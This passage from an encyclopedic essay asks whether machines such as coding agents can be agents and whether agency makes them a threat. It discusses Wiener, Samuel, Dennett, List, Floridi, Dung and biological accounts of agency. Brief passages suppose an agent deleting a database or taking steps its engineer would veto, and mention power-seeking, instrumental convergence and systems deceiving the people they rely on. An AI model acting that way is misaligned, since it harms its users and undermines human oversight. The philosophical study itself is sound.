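# Can artificial and non-human systems be agents without being a threat to humans?

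## What counts as an agent, and what counts as a threat

An artificial agent is a machine or program that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of a goal. Engineers have built simple ones for decades, and companies now sell far more capable ones that run on language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to continue a text plausibly. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether these systems are agents in any serious sense. They also disagree about whether a machine that acts on its own must endanger the people around it, a separate question that is often confused with the first.

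A coding agent is a familiar example of a language model agent, which is a language model with tools and a memory attached so that it can carry out a task over many steps. A software engineer describes a bug and asks the agent to fix it. The agent searches the files for a likely cause, rewrites some lines and runs the tests. If a test fails, the error message goes back into the model as input and the agent tries a different change. It can do all this without the engineer watching. The agent chooses the steps toward the engineer's goal, and may take some that the engineer would have vetoed.

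### Agency and autonomy

Whether the coding agent is really an agent depends on the definition. Broadly, an agent is a system that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of goals, but accounts differ on what else it needs. In *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), the computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton list seven capacities that a system can have to different degrees: representing its environment, directing resources at goals, forming expectations about the value of possible actions, choosing among those actions, planning and monitoring itself, learning from results, and doing all this with some independence. The result is an agency profile, which describes a system's agency by degree instead of testing it against a canonical definition. A motion-sensitive light switch has almost no profile, while current AI agents have much fuller ones because they form plans and sub-goals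 and act to change something in the world.

Independence, or autonomy, causes the most confusion. In the weak sense, which Chai and Railton use, a system is autonomous to the extent that it operates without outside control or intervention. In the strong sense, an autonomous system also sets or revises its own goals. The coding agent has plenty of autonomy in the weak sense but little in the strong sense, because a person gives it the task.

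Some philosophers think this gap is decisive. At a symposium in Montreal in May 2026, Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre, a researcher at McGill University, granted that AI agents interact with their environment and adapt to it, but argued that they lack self-direction because their goals come from outside (Facal 2026, *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*). This distinction is not clean, because a system that works towards an assigned end over many steps has to form sub-goals that nobody assigned, and people get many of their own ends from biology and upbringing. Another speaker, the New York University philosopher Jeff Sebo, warned against holding machines to a stricter standard than humans meet.

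Sebo's own proposal was to stop asking whether AI systems are "really" agents and to separate three levels:

- Minimal agency is goal-directed behaviour by a system that interacts with its environment and adapts to it with some autonomy. It involves no claim about beliefs or experience. The larva of a sponge, which swims towards light and looks for a place on the reef to anchor, is a fair example.
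- Intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions, so that the agent represents the world and pursues the outcomes it prefers. A dog that hunts for a ball it saw roll under the sofa seems to have this much. (Much hangs here on what it takes to have a belief, and Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", his name for predicting a system by treating it as a rational holder of beliefs and desires, is one influential approach.)
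- Rational agency adds reflection. The agent can assess itself and revise its beliefs and desires in the light of reasons, as a smoker does who comes to want not to want cigarettes. Adult humans are the standard case.

The coding agent plausibly reaches the minimal level. Whether it reaches the intentional one is where the serious disagreement lies.

Moral agency, unlike all of these, is the capacity to act on moral reasons and be answerable for what one does. We don't expect a dog to apologise, even if it has rich beliefs about its ball. Even a rational agent could revise its plans in the light of evidence and give no weight to anyone else's interests. At the same symposium, Alexis Morin-Martel drew on the philosopher P. F. Strawson to describe answerability: ordinary social life depends on treating other people as capable of explanation, apology and accountability. Philosophers disagree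 about whether this requires consciousness. According to Facal's summary, Patricia Gautrin contrasted those who tie agency to subjective experience with functionalists, who think the ability to weigh alternatives and decide in ethically relevant situations is enough. We can ask whether something is dangerous without settling that disagreement, because many dangerous things are not answerable for what they do.

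### Three ways to be dangerous

"Threat" also needs defining, because people use the word for at least three situations. The first is accidental harm, as when the coding agent deletes a customer database while tidying up. The second is misuse, in which a person directs the system at a victim and it works exactly as that person intends. The third is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, restrain or stop the system. An accident can become a loss of control if it unfolds faster than anyone can intervene. Misuse need not involve any loss of control, so keeping a system under human control is not enough to prevent it.

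### From agency to threat, and back

Two arguments recur throughout the debate. One is that a system is a threat because it is an agent, and the other is that a system is not a threat because it is not an agent. People who accept one often come to accept the other, but neither implies the other, and it is possible to reject both. Taken strictly, each relies on a universal claim, so one counterexample is enough to refute it.

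| | A threat | Not a threat |
|---|---|---|
| An agent | A hostile person | A robot vacuum cleaner |
| Not an agent | A runaway train | A stone lying in a field |

A "smart" vacuum cleaner is an example of an agent that isn't a threat. Chai and Railton see little reason not to call it an agent, though doing so may seem a stretch. It learns a map of the room by wandering about, checks the dust from time to time, and switches itself on or off accordingly. They contrast it with a grain of sand tossed around by a current. The two paths might look alike, but only the vacuum cleaner's movements are organised around a task. Anyone who demands more of an agent can instead consider a kindly neighbour, who is an agent on every account and not a threat.

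Something can be dangerous without being an agent. A runaway train has no goals, but it can kill people. Factory machinery can also kill people without having goals, because robots exert physical force on the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* points out that some robots use no AI at all.

These cases refute only the strict versions, not the weaker claim that agency makes a threat more likely or harder to contain. The vacuum cleaner is probably harmless more because it can do so little than because of its goals. Chai and Railton defend a weaker claim of this kind. A driverless taxi would be useless if the passenger had to specify every turn, and it must sometimes brake or swerve with no time to consult anyone, so the autonomy that makes it useful also reduces human control over it. The thesis of instrumental convergence is more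 ambitious. It holds that many different final goals give reason to pursue the same means, such as resources or continued operation.

Inferring that a system is safe because it is not an agent is also partly defensible. A system that pursues no goals will not act against the people trying to stop it, just as a runaway train does not work around its brakes. People can still lose control of such a system in other ways, such as when its safeguards fail or nobody notices the problem in time.

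### Wiener and Samuel, 1960

Both inferences appeared in a 1960 exchange in the journal *Science*. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was a founder of cybernetics, which Communications of the ACM described as the study of the ability of biological and mechanical systems to steer themselves toward a goal. In May, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) attacked the belief, which Wiener attributed to the man in the street, that nothing can come out of a machine which has not been put into it. People concluded from this that a machine must always remain open to human interference, and so they laughed off the dangers.

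His main evidence was a program that plays checkers. In the simplest design, the programmer picks some features of a position, such as the value of the pieces gained or lost and their mobility, and gives each a numerical weight. The machine scores every legal move and plays the one with the highest score. In the linear case the score is

w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ,

where each f measures a feature and each w is its weight. A learning machine goes further. Now and then it stops playing, goes through the record of past games, works out which weights would have gone with wins and not with losses or draws, and continues with the new weights. The programmer wrote the list of features and the rule for adjusting the weights, but not the weights that the machine ends up with. After 10 to 20 hours of this, Wiener reported, such machines could clearly outplay the person who had programmed them. He took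 this to show originality, and an escape from the programmer's fully effective control.

Winning at checkers harms nobody, so Wiener's case for danger needed two further points. The first was speed. He granted that people can in principle understand any machine they build, sooner or later, but if the machine finishes before anyone has understood what it is doing, the understanding comes too late to help. The second was the difficulty of stating what one wants. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it. A machine that learned to fight from war games with badly chosen rules might win on points and destroy the country. Wiener therefore advised us to be quite sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one we really desire.

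He also observed in the article that slaveholders wanted slaves who were both intelligent and subservient, but that complete intelligence is incompatible with complete subservience. As machines come to operate at a higher "psychological level", he argued, they get closer to the dominance over people that the novelist Samuel Butler had foreseen in the previous century.

Arthur Samuel replied in September. He worked at IBM and had written a checkers program that learned, so he knew the evidence firsthand. In excerpts reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insisted on the principle that Wiener had rejected, that barring the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that a machine is not a genie and has no will. Any intentions it seems to have are, in his view, the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from those by rules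 the programmer specified. He wrote that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

Samuel inferred that machines are not a threat because they are not agents. In his 1960 reply he argued that the machine has no will of its own, and two years later, in *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) concluded that artificial intelligence is "neither a myth nor a threat to man". He connected the two claims most clearly in comments he wrote much later on one of Wiener's earlier, calmer papers. Samuel (1981) approved of Wiener's old view that the dangers of the machine are "not those of an independent will" and merely embody human stupidity and shortcomings. He thought the later Wiener almost paranoid, and accused Wiener's followers of blaming the computer for man's failings.

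By then, though, Samuel had stopped denying that computers involve danger and was only saying whose fault it is. He may well have been right about that, but knowing who is at fault does not remove the danger.

Wiener inferred threat from agency only in his passage about slaves, which is the weakest part of his article. A clever slave is hard to rule because his wishes conflict with his master's, but nothing in the checkers example suggests that the machine wished for anything beyond the game. Samuel's reply answers this passage well. It does not address the bottle factory example, which requires no will, only a literal instruction and an owner who finds out too late. Samuel even concedes most of what Wiener needed for that example when he discusses subsidiary intentions, since a programmer can write a rule without foreseeing all its consequences.

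Later events did not settle the dispute between Wiener and Samuel. In 1981 Samuel judged that Wiener's fears had proved largely unjustified, and Freethink's sceptical retelling, *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, also concludes that his prophecies did not come true. But a checkers program could only play checkers, so its harmlessness is weak evidence about systems that can do more. The computer scientist Stuart Russell later used Wiener's observations to question assumptions underlying the whole field of AI, according to *Toward Ethical AIED* (2022), a text on AI in education. Anandi Hattiangadi of Stockholm University took a position closer to Samuel's at the Montreal symposium, where she denied that present language models have beliefs, desires or intentions. She still considered them a risk, and thought the more immediate danger was that people would treat them as agents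 and trust them too much.

Her worry is about how people react to talk of agency, and testing it takes different evidence from testing a claim about the machines. Surveys and experiments on people can measure what such talk does to trust or fear, but not whether a machine has goals. Conceptual argument can settle what the word "agent" requires, though it cannot show that a particular system meets the requirement. Laboratory work on non-living matter can establish how much goal-like behaviour arises without life or a brain. With formal definitions and theorems, researchers can prove what follows from a set of assumptions, but real systems may not satisfy those assumptions. Experiments on language models show what the models do under conditions that a researcher arranged, which may not resemble ordinary use. Incident reports describe ordinary use, or something close to it, but investigators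 usually have to reconstruct the causes afterwards, and the same event can often be interpreted as an accident, a misuse or the first sign of a loss of control.

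## Arguments that artificial systems can be agents

People who argue that a machine can be an agent usually propose a test for agency that requires neither a biological body nor consciousness, then point to a machine that passes it. Critics generally accept that the machine passes, but object that the test is too easy, because many things that nobody would call agents also pass it, or that the result depends on who applies it. Much of the later work tries to answer these two objections.

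### Purpose as feedback

The first influential test came out of wartime engineering. Years before he warned about learning machines, Wiener worked with the engineer Julian Bigelow on an anti-aircraft predictor, a device meant to use tracking data to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, this project led to an essay that was central to the founding of the field. Wiener and Bigelow wrote the essay with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth.

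In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) studied how an object and its surroundings affect each other, ignoring the object's materials and inner structure. They called behaviour active when the object itself supplies the energy, so a thrown stone behaves passively. They called active behaviour purposeful when we can interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object has a definite relation in time or space to something else. They reserved "teleological" for purposeful behaviour that uses negative feedback. If g is the goal's position and x the machine's, the error is e = g − x, and signals from the goal steer the machine so that e shrinks.

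Their argument is short:

1. A system has a purpose of its own if signals from a goal correct its behaviour towards that goal.
2. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism corrects its course in this way.
3. So at least one machine has a purpose of its own.

Not every machine qualifies as an agent. A clock runs in an orderly way but does not move towards any particular final condition. A gun can be used for a purpose but has no purpose of its own, since its owner can also fire it at random.

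To show that animals and machines both use feedback, Rosenblueth and colleagues described how it fails in each. A machine that follows a moving light may overshoot, correct too much, overshoot further the other way and finally miss. Patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement, make a very similar error when they lift a glass of water. Their hand swings more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. This similarity is good evidence that feedback guides human movement, but much weaker evidence that a machine such as a torpedo wants anything.

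The philosopher Richard Taylor criticized the essay in 1950, and Rosenblueth and Wiener wrote in *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior* that he objected to almost all of it. His most damaging point was that the definition counts far too many things as purposeful, because everything that moves ends up in some definite relation to something. For example, the definition would let us call a pond the goal of a firework that burns its own fuel and lands there. We could reply that nobody meant the firework to land there, but then we would be defining the machine's purpose by a human one. Taylor thought that purposeful behaviour requires a desire for some outcome and a belief about how to bring it about.

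The best reply relies on feedback rather than final conditions. A torpedo turns if its target ship moves, but a firework lands in the same place even if someone moves the pond. Rosenblueth and Wiener, quoted in *The Things We Do*, also asked what difference it makes to our analysis of a car chasing a man whether a human driver or mechanical controls steer the car. Falk, in *Purpose, Feedback, and Evolution*, later defended the feedback account against Taylor and argued that evolution explains how such systems arise in nature.

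Requiring feedback excludes the firework but includes the flush toilet, whose tank refills to the same level after every flush. One can either accept that a toilet has a purpose in a very minimal sense or conclude that feedback is only one ingredient of agency. The second option seems better, since the 1943 test was not meant to detect beliefs or desires.

Purpose in this sense has little to do with danger. A homing torpedo and a toilet both have it, but the toilet is harmless, and a gun kills people without having it. Purpose does affect how you can escape. Stepping aside may save you from a bullet, but a homing torpedo changes course to follow a target that moves out of its path.

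### The intentional stance

Dennett's proposal brings back beliefs and desires without requiring anyone to find them inside the machine. To predict a system from the intentional stance, you work out what it ought to believe given its situation, what it ought to want, and what it would then be rational to do. The physical stance instead predicts from the laws of nature and the system's physical make-up. Someone playing against a chess program can expect it to take an undefended queen without knowing anything about its circuits. For Dennett, this kind of predictive success is the whole test. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) quotes his definition, on which a system counts as intentional if the intentional stance yields plenty of useful predictions about it. Some programs are predictable in this way, so they have beliefs and desires in the only sense that Dennett thinks anyone needs.

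Dennett answered the objection that a program is just a mechanism by arguing that people are mechanisms too, each made of roughly a hundred trillion mindless cells. Having mindless parts therefore can't rule out agency in a program without also ruling it out in people.

A more serious worry is that the intentional stance is more useful to some observers than to others, which seems to make agency depend on the observer. A child may find it somewhat easier to predict a toaster by thinking of it as spiteful. A being that could track every particle in a human body would not need the intentional stance to predict us, but we would still be agents.

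Dennett replied that the intentional stance picks out real patterns. Someone who predicted the path of every electron in the chess computer could still miss that the program would have taken the queen by a different route if the first had been blocked. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Leonard Dung adopts this view for the simplest kind of goal, which he takes to be an objective pattern of behaviour that the stance lets us see. On this reading, people can be wrong about a system's goals, as the child is about the toaster's.

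Many people can also be wrong about whether a system is an agent. Symons and Abumusab (2024), in *Social Agency for Artifacts*, argue that common sense is poorly equipped to detect agency in sophisticated AI, and that market pressure will push companies to make products that exploit weaknesses in human social psychology. This is a stronger objection to the stance as an everyday habit than as a method, because a careful observer can compare its predictions with those of a simpler explanation and count the errors. Mathematical versions of the stance do roughly that.

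The method does not depend on what the goals are. We predict the behavior of a guide dog and an attack dog in the same way, and predicting either one correctly makes it easier to handle.

### Christian List's three conditions

Christian List, a philosopher at LMU Munich, treats successful explanation as evidence of agency, whereas Dennett treats it as the definition. A driving licence is similarly good evidence that someone can drive, but it isn't the ability itself. Physicists believe in gravity because the best explanations of how things move assume it. By the same reasoning, if the best explanation of a system treats it as an agent, we have evidence that it is one, especially if we cannot do without that explanation.

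List uses this idea to ask whether a machine could have free will, which on his account requires three things:

- Intentional agency: the system acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: it has more than one course of action open to it.
- Causal control: its beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does.

List defines a belief as a representation of what things are like, and a desire as a representation of a target state or a ranking of possible states. A driverless car plausibly has both. When it approaches a junction as a pedestrian steps off the kerb, it keeps an estimate of where the pedestrian is and gives stopping a higher score than driving on.

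The second condition looks harder to meet, because the car's software may be deterministic. If its present state fixes its next one, it never faces a real choice. List answers that what is possible depends on the level of description. For example, two exact electronic states of the car might both realise the broader state "approaching a junction with a pedestrian ahead", though one must lead to braking and the other to driving on. Each exact state allows only one action, but the broader state allows both. Agents and choices belong to the broader level, so the alternatives that matter are the ones available there.

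The objection that M leaves both outcomes open only because it omits the details applies equally to people if their brains are deterministic, so it cannot show that machines in particular lack choices. A tossed coin also has alternative possibilities in this sense, as List's point about levels implies, but it fails the first condition, and all three must hold together.

The car's representation of a pedestrian causally controls its braking if two counterfactual claims are true. The car would not have braked if it had not represented a pedestrian, and it would still have braked if it had represented one in similar circumstances, such as slightly different light and a different pattern of current in its chips. When both claims are true, the representation explains the braking better than any exact electronic state does, because the car would have braked without that state. Engineers could check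 this by altering the representation and watching what the car does.

Language models are a more contested case. They give inconsistent answers to different prompts, and some critics call them "stochastic parrots" that merely produce statistically fitting text. List responds by citing the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann, who argue that a system trained only to predict text might still form beliefs, because an accurate representation of the world helps with prediction. He also cites an experiment by the researchers Gurnee and Tegmark, who found individual units inside language models that reliably encode coordinates in space and time. This finding supports the claim about beliefs but isn't evidence of desires, since a system can represent where cities are without wanting anything.

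List's test is stricter than the one from 1943. He excludes the thermostat because a mechanical explanation of it is complete and simpler than treating it as a rudimentary agent that "wants" 20 degrees. He also excludes a simple chess computer, whose behaviour we can describe as a fixed rule that takes each position to the next. This second exclusion is shaky because stating the rule may require saying that the machine makes whichever move scores best. List concedes in a note that one could then argue that we have not really eliminated the language of choice.

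There is also a problem with his remark that a system may qualify as an agent once it is so complex that other explanations become practically infeasible. Feasibility depends on how much we know, so the case for calling a machine an agent could weaken as our science improves. Complexity also isn't enough to show agency. A storm is too complex to compute molecule by molecule, but attributing beliefs to it doesn't improve our forecasts. The evidence for agency has to come mainly from how well the intentional explanation works.

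On List's account, free will need not make a system unpredictable, which removes one reason to see it as a threat to human control. List dislikes alcohol and reliably orders something else, and the choice is still his even though his friends can predict it. He also thinks agency can make a machine easier to understand. If a system has stable states that work like beliefs and goals, its users can ask why it refused a loan and get an intelligible answer, provided the answer cites the states that produced the refusal.

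Free will is also not enough for moral responsibility, which List says requires a capacity for moral thought as well. Great apes plausibly have free will but largely lack that capacity. List extends the argument to corporations, which economists routinely explain as agents that choose between options to make a profit, whether the business is a village bakery or an arms dealer.

### Levels of abstraction

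In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders define agency without requiring beliefs or desires. On their account, we must first choose a level of abstraction, which is roughly a list of the features we will observe. A system is an agent at that level if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptable. It is interactive if it and its environment act on each other, autonomous if it can change its state without an immediate outside cause, and adaptable if its interactions can change the rules by which it moves from state to state.

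The learning checkers program that Wiener and Samuel argued about meets all three criteria at the level of the board. It responds to its opponent's moves, goes through old games when nobody is playing, and changes how it chooses moves as a result. At the level of the code, the program is not adaptable, because it follows a fixed procedure for adjusting the weights. Wiener was describing the program at the first level and Samuel at the second, which partly explains why each thought the other had missed something obvious.

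This seems to make agency a matter of opinion again, since anyone who dislikes the verdict can change the level of description. A defender can reply that the level must be stated explicitly and suit the purpose of the inquiry, and that the facts then determine whether the system is an agent. For example, a player who wants to win should look at the machine's moves, while a programmer looking for a fault should look at its code. That reply is fair for practical purposes, but it will not satisfy someone who wants to know whether the machine is an agent independently of any level, because this approach gives no answer to that question.

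Floridi and Sanders reserved free will for beings with special internal states like those of humans, so their standard looks stricter than List's. List thinks the difference is partly in how they use the term. He quotes them as granting that artificial agents "could have acted differently had they chosen differently", which is most of what he means by free will.

Floridi argued in a 2023 book, and again in 2025, that AI is a new form of agency without intelligence. In his view, engineers have built machines that act successfully without the understanding people would need for the same task. Chai and Railton argue that agency and intelligence evolved together, because an agent can test an expectation by acting on it. They point to AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself and improved as its developers removed human input. Still, they accept that a sponge larva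 is a very simple agent, so they too allow some agency without much intelligence. The dispute is about the most capable systems, and it depends partly on how broadly "intelligence" is defined.

If Floridi is right, a machine's lack of understanding is little reassurance. A trading program can lose a large amount of money without understanding what money is. Adaptability also makes a system harder to assess, because today's test results may no longer apply after its rules have changed. Whether that is dangerous depends on what the system controls.

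### Agency by degrees

Longin (2020) argues in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence* that agency comes in degrees, because neither of two yes-or-no accounts can distinguish a humanoid robot from a piece of diagnostic software. On the narrow account, which derives from the philosopher Donald Davidson, an action must be caused in the right way by the agent's own beliefs and desires, and Longin thinks no AI system has these. On the broad account, an agent only has to be distinct from its environment, be the source of its own activity and regulate that activity by some norm. Longin thinks every AI system meets these conditions, since each one minimises an error or maximises a reward.

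The second half of the dilemma is open to dispute. The researchers who proposed the broad account doubted that it fits machines, because they required the norms to be the system's own, and defenders of biological accounts of agency make the same argument. But the case for treating agency as a matter of degree doesn't depend on that half of the dilemma. Symons and Abumusab reject a single threshold mainly because it makes it harder to study how systems differ.

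Chai and Railton explain why their seven capacities belong together. Expectation, for example, combines a representation of the situation with the values that the system's goals give to possible outcomes, so that the expected value of an action a is

EV(a) = Σ P(o | a) · V(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, P(o | a) is the probability of an outcome if the system does a, and V(o) is its value. Choices and plans can draw on these values, and learning corrects the probabilities when the world does something unexpected. A machine in which several of the capacities work together is, in their view, some kind of agent, however limited.

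Dung uses five dimensions and says what it takes to score on each:

- Goal-directedness begins with aiming for certain states in many kinds of situation and maintaining them against disturbance. At a high level the system represents how good an outcome is separately from which actions lead to it, and chooses by combining the two.
- Autonomy begins with starting one's own activity. At a high level the system also relies more on what it has learned than on what its designers built in.
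- Efficacy is the power to affect the world without someone else in between. It is absent when a person has to carry out every action, low when a person supervises or the surroundings are only virtual, and high when the system acts on the physical world unassisted.
- Planning begins with a learned sensitivity to the fact that one step is useful for a later one, and rises with how far ahead the system can plan.
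- Intentionality is acting for reasons. Dung thinks it is enough to have beliefs and to be able to reflect on one's reasons and then endorse or revise them.

Experiments can test these criteria. To find out whether a rat acts on the value of an outcome or only from habit, psychologists teach it to press a lever for food, then make the food unattractive by pairing it with illness. They then give the rat the lever again, but pressing it no longer delivers food. A rat that was acting on the food's value presses less, while one acting from habit keeps pressing. A similar test for a coding agent could involve telling it halfway through a task that a feature is no longer needed, and checking whether it drops the steps that served only that feature.

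Dung gives goal-directedness special status among the five dimensions. A robot that moved entirely at random would initiate its own movements and affect the world, but he would not call it an agent because its movements would serve no goal. He holds that one system has more agency than another, without qualification, only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one.

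Dung chooses these five dimensions because he finds the resulting account useful. Each dimension has a precedent in the literature, none requires a biological body or consciousness, and a profile is more informative than a yes or no. He leaves open whether this usefulness shows that he has captured the nature of agency or only that he has made a good tool. A follower of Davidson could accept every profile and still insist that only the last dimension is agency proper. Dung's argument does not refute this view, but it narrows the disagreement, because both sides could agree on what a given machine can do.

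### Three machines compared

Dung's criteria are specific enough to classify a thermostat, a robot vacuum cleaner or a coding agent such as Claude Code or Cursor Agent, though he does not discuss these examples.

| Dimension | Thermostat | Robot vacuum cleaner | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Minimal: it restores one temperature after many kinds of disturbance | Minimal: it gets floors clean in rooms with different layouts | Higher: it tries a new approach when a test fails, and can take on many different goals |
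| Autonomy | Minimal: it turns on the heating unprompted, but learns nothing | Somewhat higher: it starts itself and learns a map | Mixed: it waits for a task, but learned most of what it knows |
| Efficacy | High but narrow: it controls the heating with nobody in between | High but narrow: it removes dust without supervision | Variable: it depends on whether a person must approve its changes |
| Planning | None: it reacts to the present temperature | Slight at most: it uses a learned map, but its cleaning routine is built in | Substantial: it looks for the cause of a bug because that will help it choose an edit |
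| Intentionality | None: it has no beliefs to reflect on | None: its map serves one fixed task, and it cannot consider its reasons | Disputed: it revises its diagnosis and gives reasons, but these may not be what drives it |

Dung's account allows a thermostat some degree of agency, while List's allows it none. Dung asks whether ascribing a goal to the device is helpful, and List asks whether it is necessary. Someone who thinks a mechanical description makes the goal redundant can set the thermostat's degree of agency to zero, in which case it is not an agent on Dung's account either.

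The coding agent's surprisingly low score for starting itself may have more to do with the criterion than with the system. Dung observes that ChatGPT does nothing until someone gives it a prompt, and most coding agents also wait for instructions, while a thermostat acts without being prompted. List compares a system on standby to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant rather than absent. A programmer could also set a coding agent to start whenever a bug report arrives, which would raise its score without changing how it works.

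Under Dung's rule for comparisons, we can't say that a coding agent has more agency overall than a thermostat, because it ranks far higher on planning but lower on self-starting. The vacuum cleaner does have more agency than the thermostat, because it ranks at least as high on every dimension and higher on learning.

Dung goes further than most in connecting agency to danger, though he calls the connection controversial. He suggests that a system without goals will not systematically seek power, that one that depends on people to start it or act for it is easier to stop, and that one that cannot plan far ahead is unlikely to gain much power. He is unsure how intentionality affects the danger, since a system that can reflect on its goals might become less predictable or might reconsider a dangerous goal. He also notes that a system with little autonomy or efficacy can still do great harm if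 someone uses it as a weapon or if it deceives the people it relies on.

None of the five dimensions measures how much damage a system could do. Efficacy comes closest, but it measures whether a system acts on the world without a person in between, so a thermostat scores well. The profile also leaves out what the system's goal is. Two copies of the same coding agent, one instructed to repair a hospital's software and the other to break into it, would have identical profiles.

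## Arguments that only living or self-directed beings are agents

Engineers can build feedback, planning and a model of the world into a machine, so a machine can meet any definition of agency based on those features. Some philosophers think such definitions leave out what matters most. A bacterium must keep itself going or die, while nothing comparable happens to a chatbot that gives a bad answer. Others care more about where goals come from, and object that a machine only works towards ends that people have given it. The two arguments often appear together, but they rest on different ideas of what makes a goal your own, so a reply to one may not answer the other.

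### Individuality, asymmetry and normativity

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde compared definitions of "agent" from robotics, AI and biology to find what the definitions had in common. They concluded that an agent is, at a minimum, a system that does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in some environment. They turned this into three conditions and argued that a system must meet all three to be an agent.

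Individuality means that a system distinguishes itself from its surroundings without relying on an observer to do so. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because we find it useful to group them, whereas a living cell makes the membrane and the chemicals that hold it together. Barandiaran and colleagues support this condition with a regress argument. If a thing were an individual only because an observer treated it as one, that observer would also have to be an individual and would need another observer, without end. This shows that some individuals must define themselves, but not that every agent must, since a robot could owe its boundaries to a designer and still do things within them.

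Interactional asymmetry means that the system is an active source of what happens between it and its environment. This is surprisingly hard to define. We can't just ask whose energy drives the movement, because a gliding bird uses mostly the wind's and is still flying somewhere. Nor do statistics on what influences what help much, because someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it follow nearly the same path. Barandiaran and colleagues suggest that an agent changes the conditions under which it and the world affect each other:

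dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

Δp = H(S), over a limited time T, where p is part of Q

Here S is the state of the system, E is the state of its environment, and Q stands for the constraints on how they interact. The first two lines treat the system and the environment alike, but the third adds an asymmetry because the system's own state alters some of the constraints. The diver alters them when her muscles push her off the edge and gravity takes over, while the person who slips ends up in the same free fall without having altered them this way.

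Normativity means that the system regulates its activity by a standard that it can fail to meet. The tremors of Parkinson's disease come from the patient's own body, but they aren't her actions, because they aren't regulated by any goal of hers. A planet's orbit doesn't meet the condition either, because a planet can't fail to obey the law of gravity. A bacterium's search for food does meet it, because the bacterium can fail to find food, and this is a failure because it needs food to stay alive, regardless of what an observer thinks.

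To be an agent, a system must be an individual, have needs, and act to meet them itself. A kitten warmed by its mother is an individual and needs to stay warm, but it isn't the agent here because its mother does the warming. Similarly, a patient on an operating table isn't performing the operation.

Tomczyk points out in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that none of the conditions mentions life. She uses this approach to argue that groups, and systems combining people with machines, can be autonomous agents. Barandiaran and colleagues also say their definition is not restricted to living organisms. It requires an organisation that adaptively regulates its interactions with its environment and helps to sustain itself by doing so. Living things are the clearest examples, but an artificial system that really maintained itself could qualify.

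### A bacterium and a language model

*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) applies the three conditions to a bacterium swimming towards sugar. The bacterium's metabolism continually produces its own parts, including the membrane around them. That way of living makes sugar good for it and some other chemicals poisonous. The bacterium also adjusts its movement to reach more sugar. It therefore meets all three conditions without a brain, and presumably without a concept of sugar.

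Language models do much worse. People build, power and repair them, so they fail the individuality condition. It isn't even clear what we should test. The candidates include the text being processed, the fixed set of mathematical operations that transforms it, and the hardware, which works the same way whatever the text is about.

Barandiaran and Almendros argue that language models also fail the normativity condition. During training, engineers adjust a model to reduce an error or increase a reward that they chose, and the model has nothing to lose if it performs badly. As further evidence, the two philosophers observe that a model can often find its own mistakes when asked to, but doesn't detect them otherwise.

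This last piece of evidence is out of date, because coding agents now read error messages and correct their own failed changes. A defender could fairly reply that the error message is just another prompt and that the engineer still decided what counts as success, but would then have to give up the claim that the system can't detect failure. The objection would then depend entirely on who set the standard and whether anything is at stake for the system.

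Asymmetry is the condition that language models come closest to meeting. A bare model does nothing until a prompt arrives, and then passively runs through its calculation. But each piece of text it produces becomes part of its next input. Developers also add memory, planning, self-checking and tools, and sometimes connect several models, so the system can partly change the conditions that shape what it does next. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the result to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and guides himself with notes and photographs.

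They conclude that language models are not autonomous agents, because partly meeting one condition can't make up for failing the others. They prefer to call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks". They also distinguish an action, which has a purpose for whoever performs it, from an operation, which a mechanism carries out. An accountant and a calculator can both add up a column of figures, but only the accountant acts. At the Montreal symposium that Facal summarised, Barandiaran described current AI as intelligence without agency, the reverse of Floridi's "agency without intelligence".

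Some of this disagreement is about words. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that suitably extended language models may already be "autonomous agents" if the term just means automatic systems that efficiently complete a series of tasks. They also accept that a language model can count as an agent if having a mind consists in drawing inferences from representations of the world, but they reject that theory of mind because they think action requires a body or a way of life that the agent itself sustains. So new evidence of representations inside language models won't change their view much. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that these models satisfy key requirements for internal representation. Their argument is a good reply to the objection that language models can't have beliefs, but not to the objection that they have nothing at stake.

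One can also deny that language models are agents without appealing to biology. van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, propose a threshold for agency that requires neither life nor consciousness. They hold that some things must be up to an agent. For example, it is up to a cat whether to push a glass off the table, but not whether to shed hair. An agent's actions and goals must also depend on what it has learned as an individual, what it can do, and its surroundings, and its actions must in turn affect these factors.

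Language models had not reached that threshold when van Lier and Muñoz-Gil wrote, but the researchers thought that combining existing extensions might get a machine there. They also classify single-celled organisms as merely self-regulating, because how such an organism responds to light seems to depend on its species rather than its own experience. The other account treats the bacterium as a model agent, so the two accounts agree about language models but disagree about bacteria. Anyone who uses the bacterium as the standard has to explain why staying alive matters more than learning from experience.

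### The argument from borrowed goals

The other argument concerns the origin of a machine's goals. Put as simply as possible, it goes like this:

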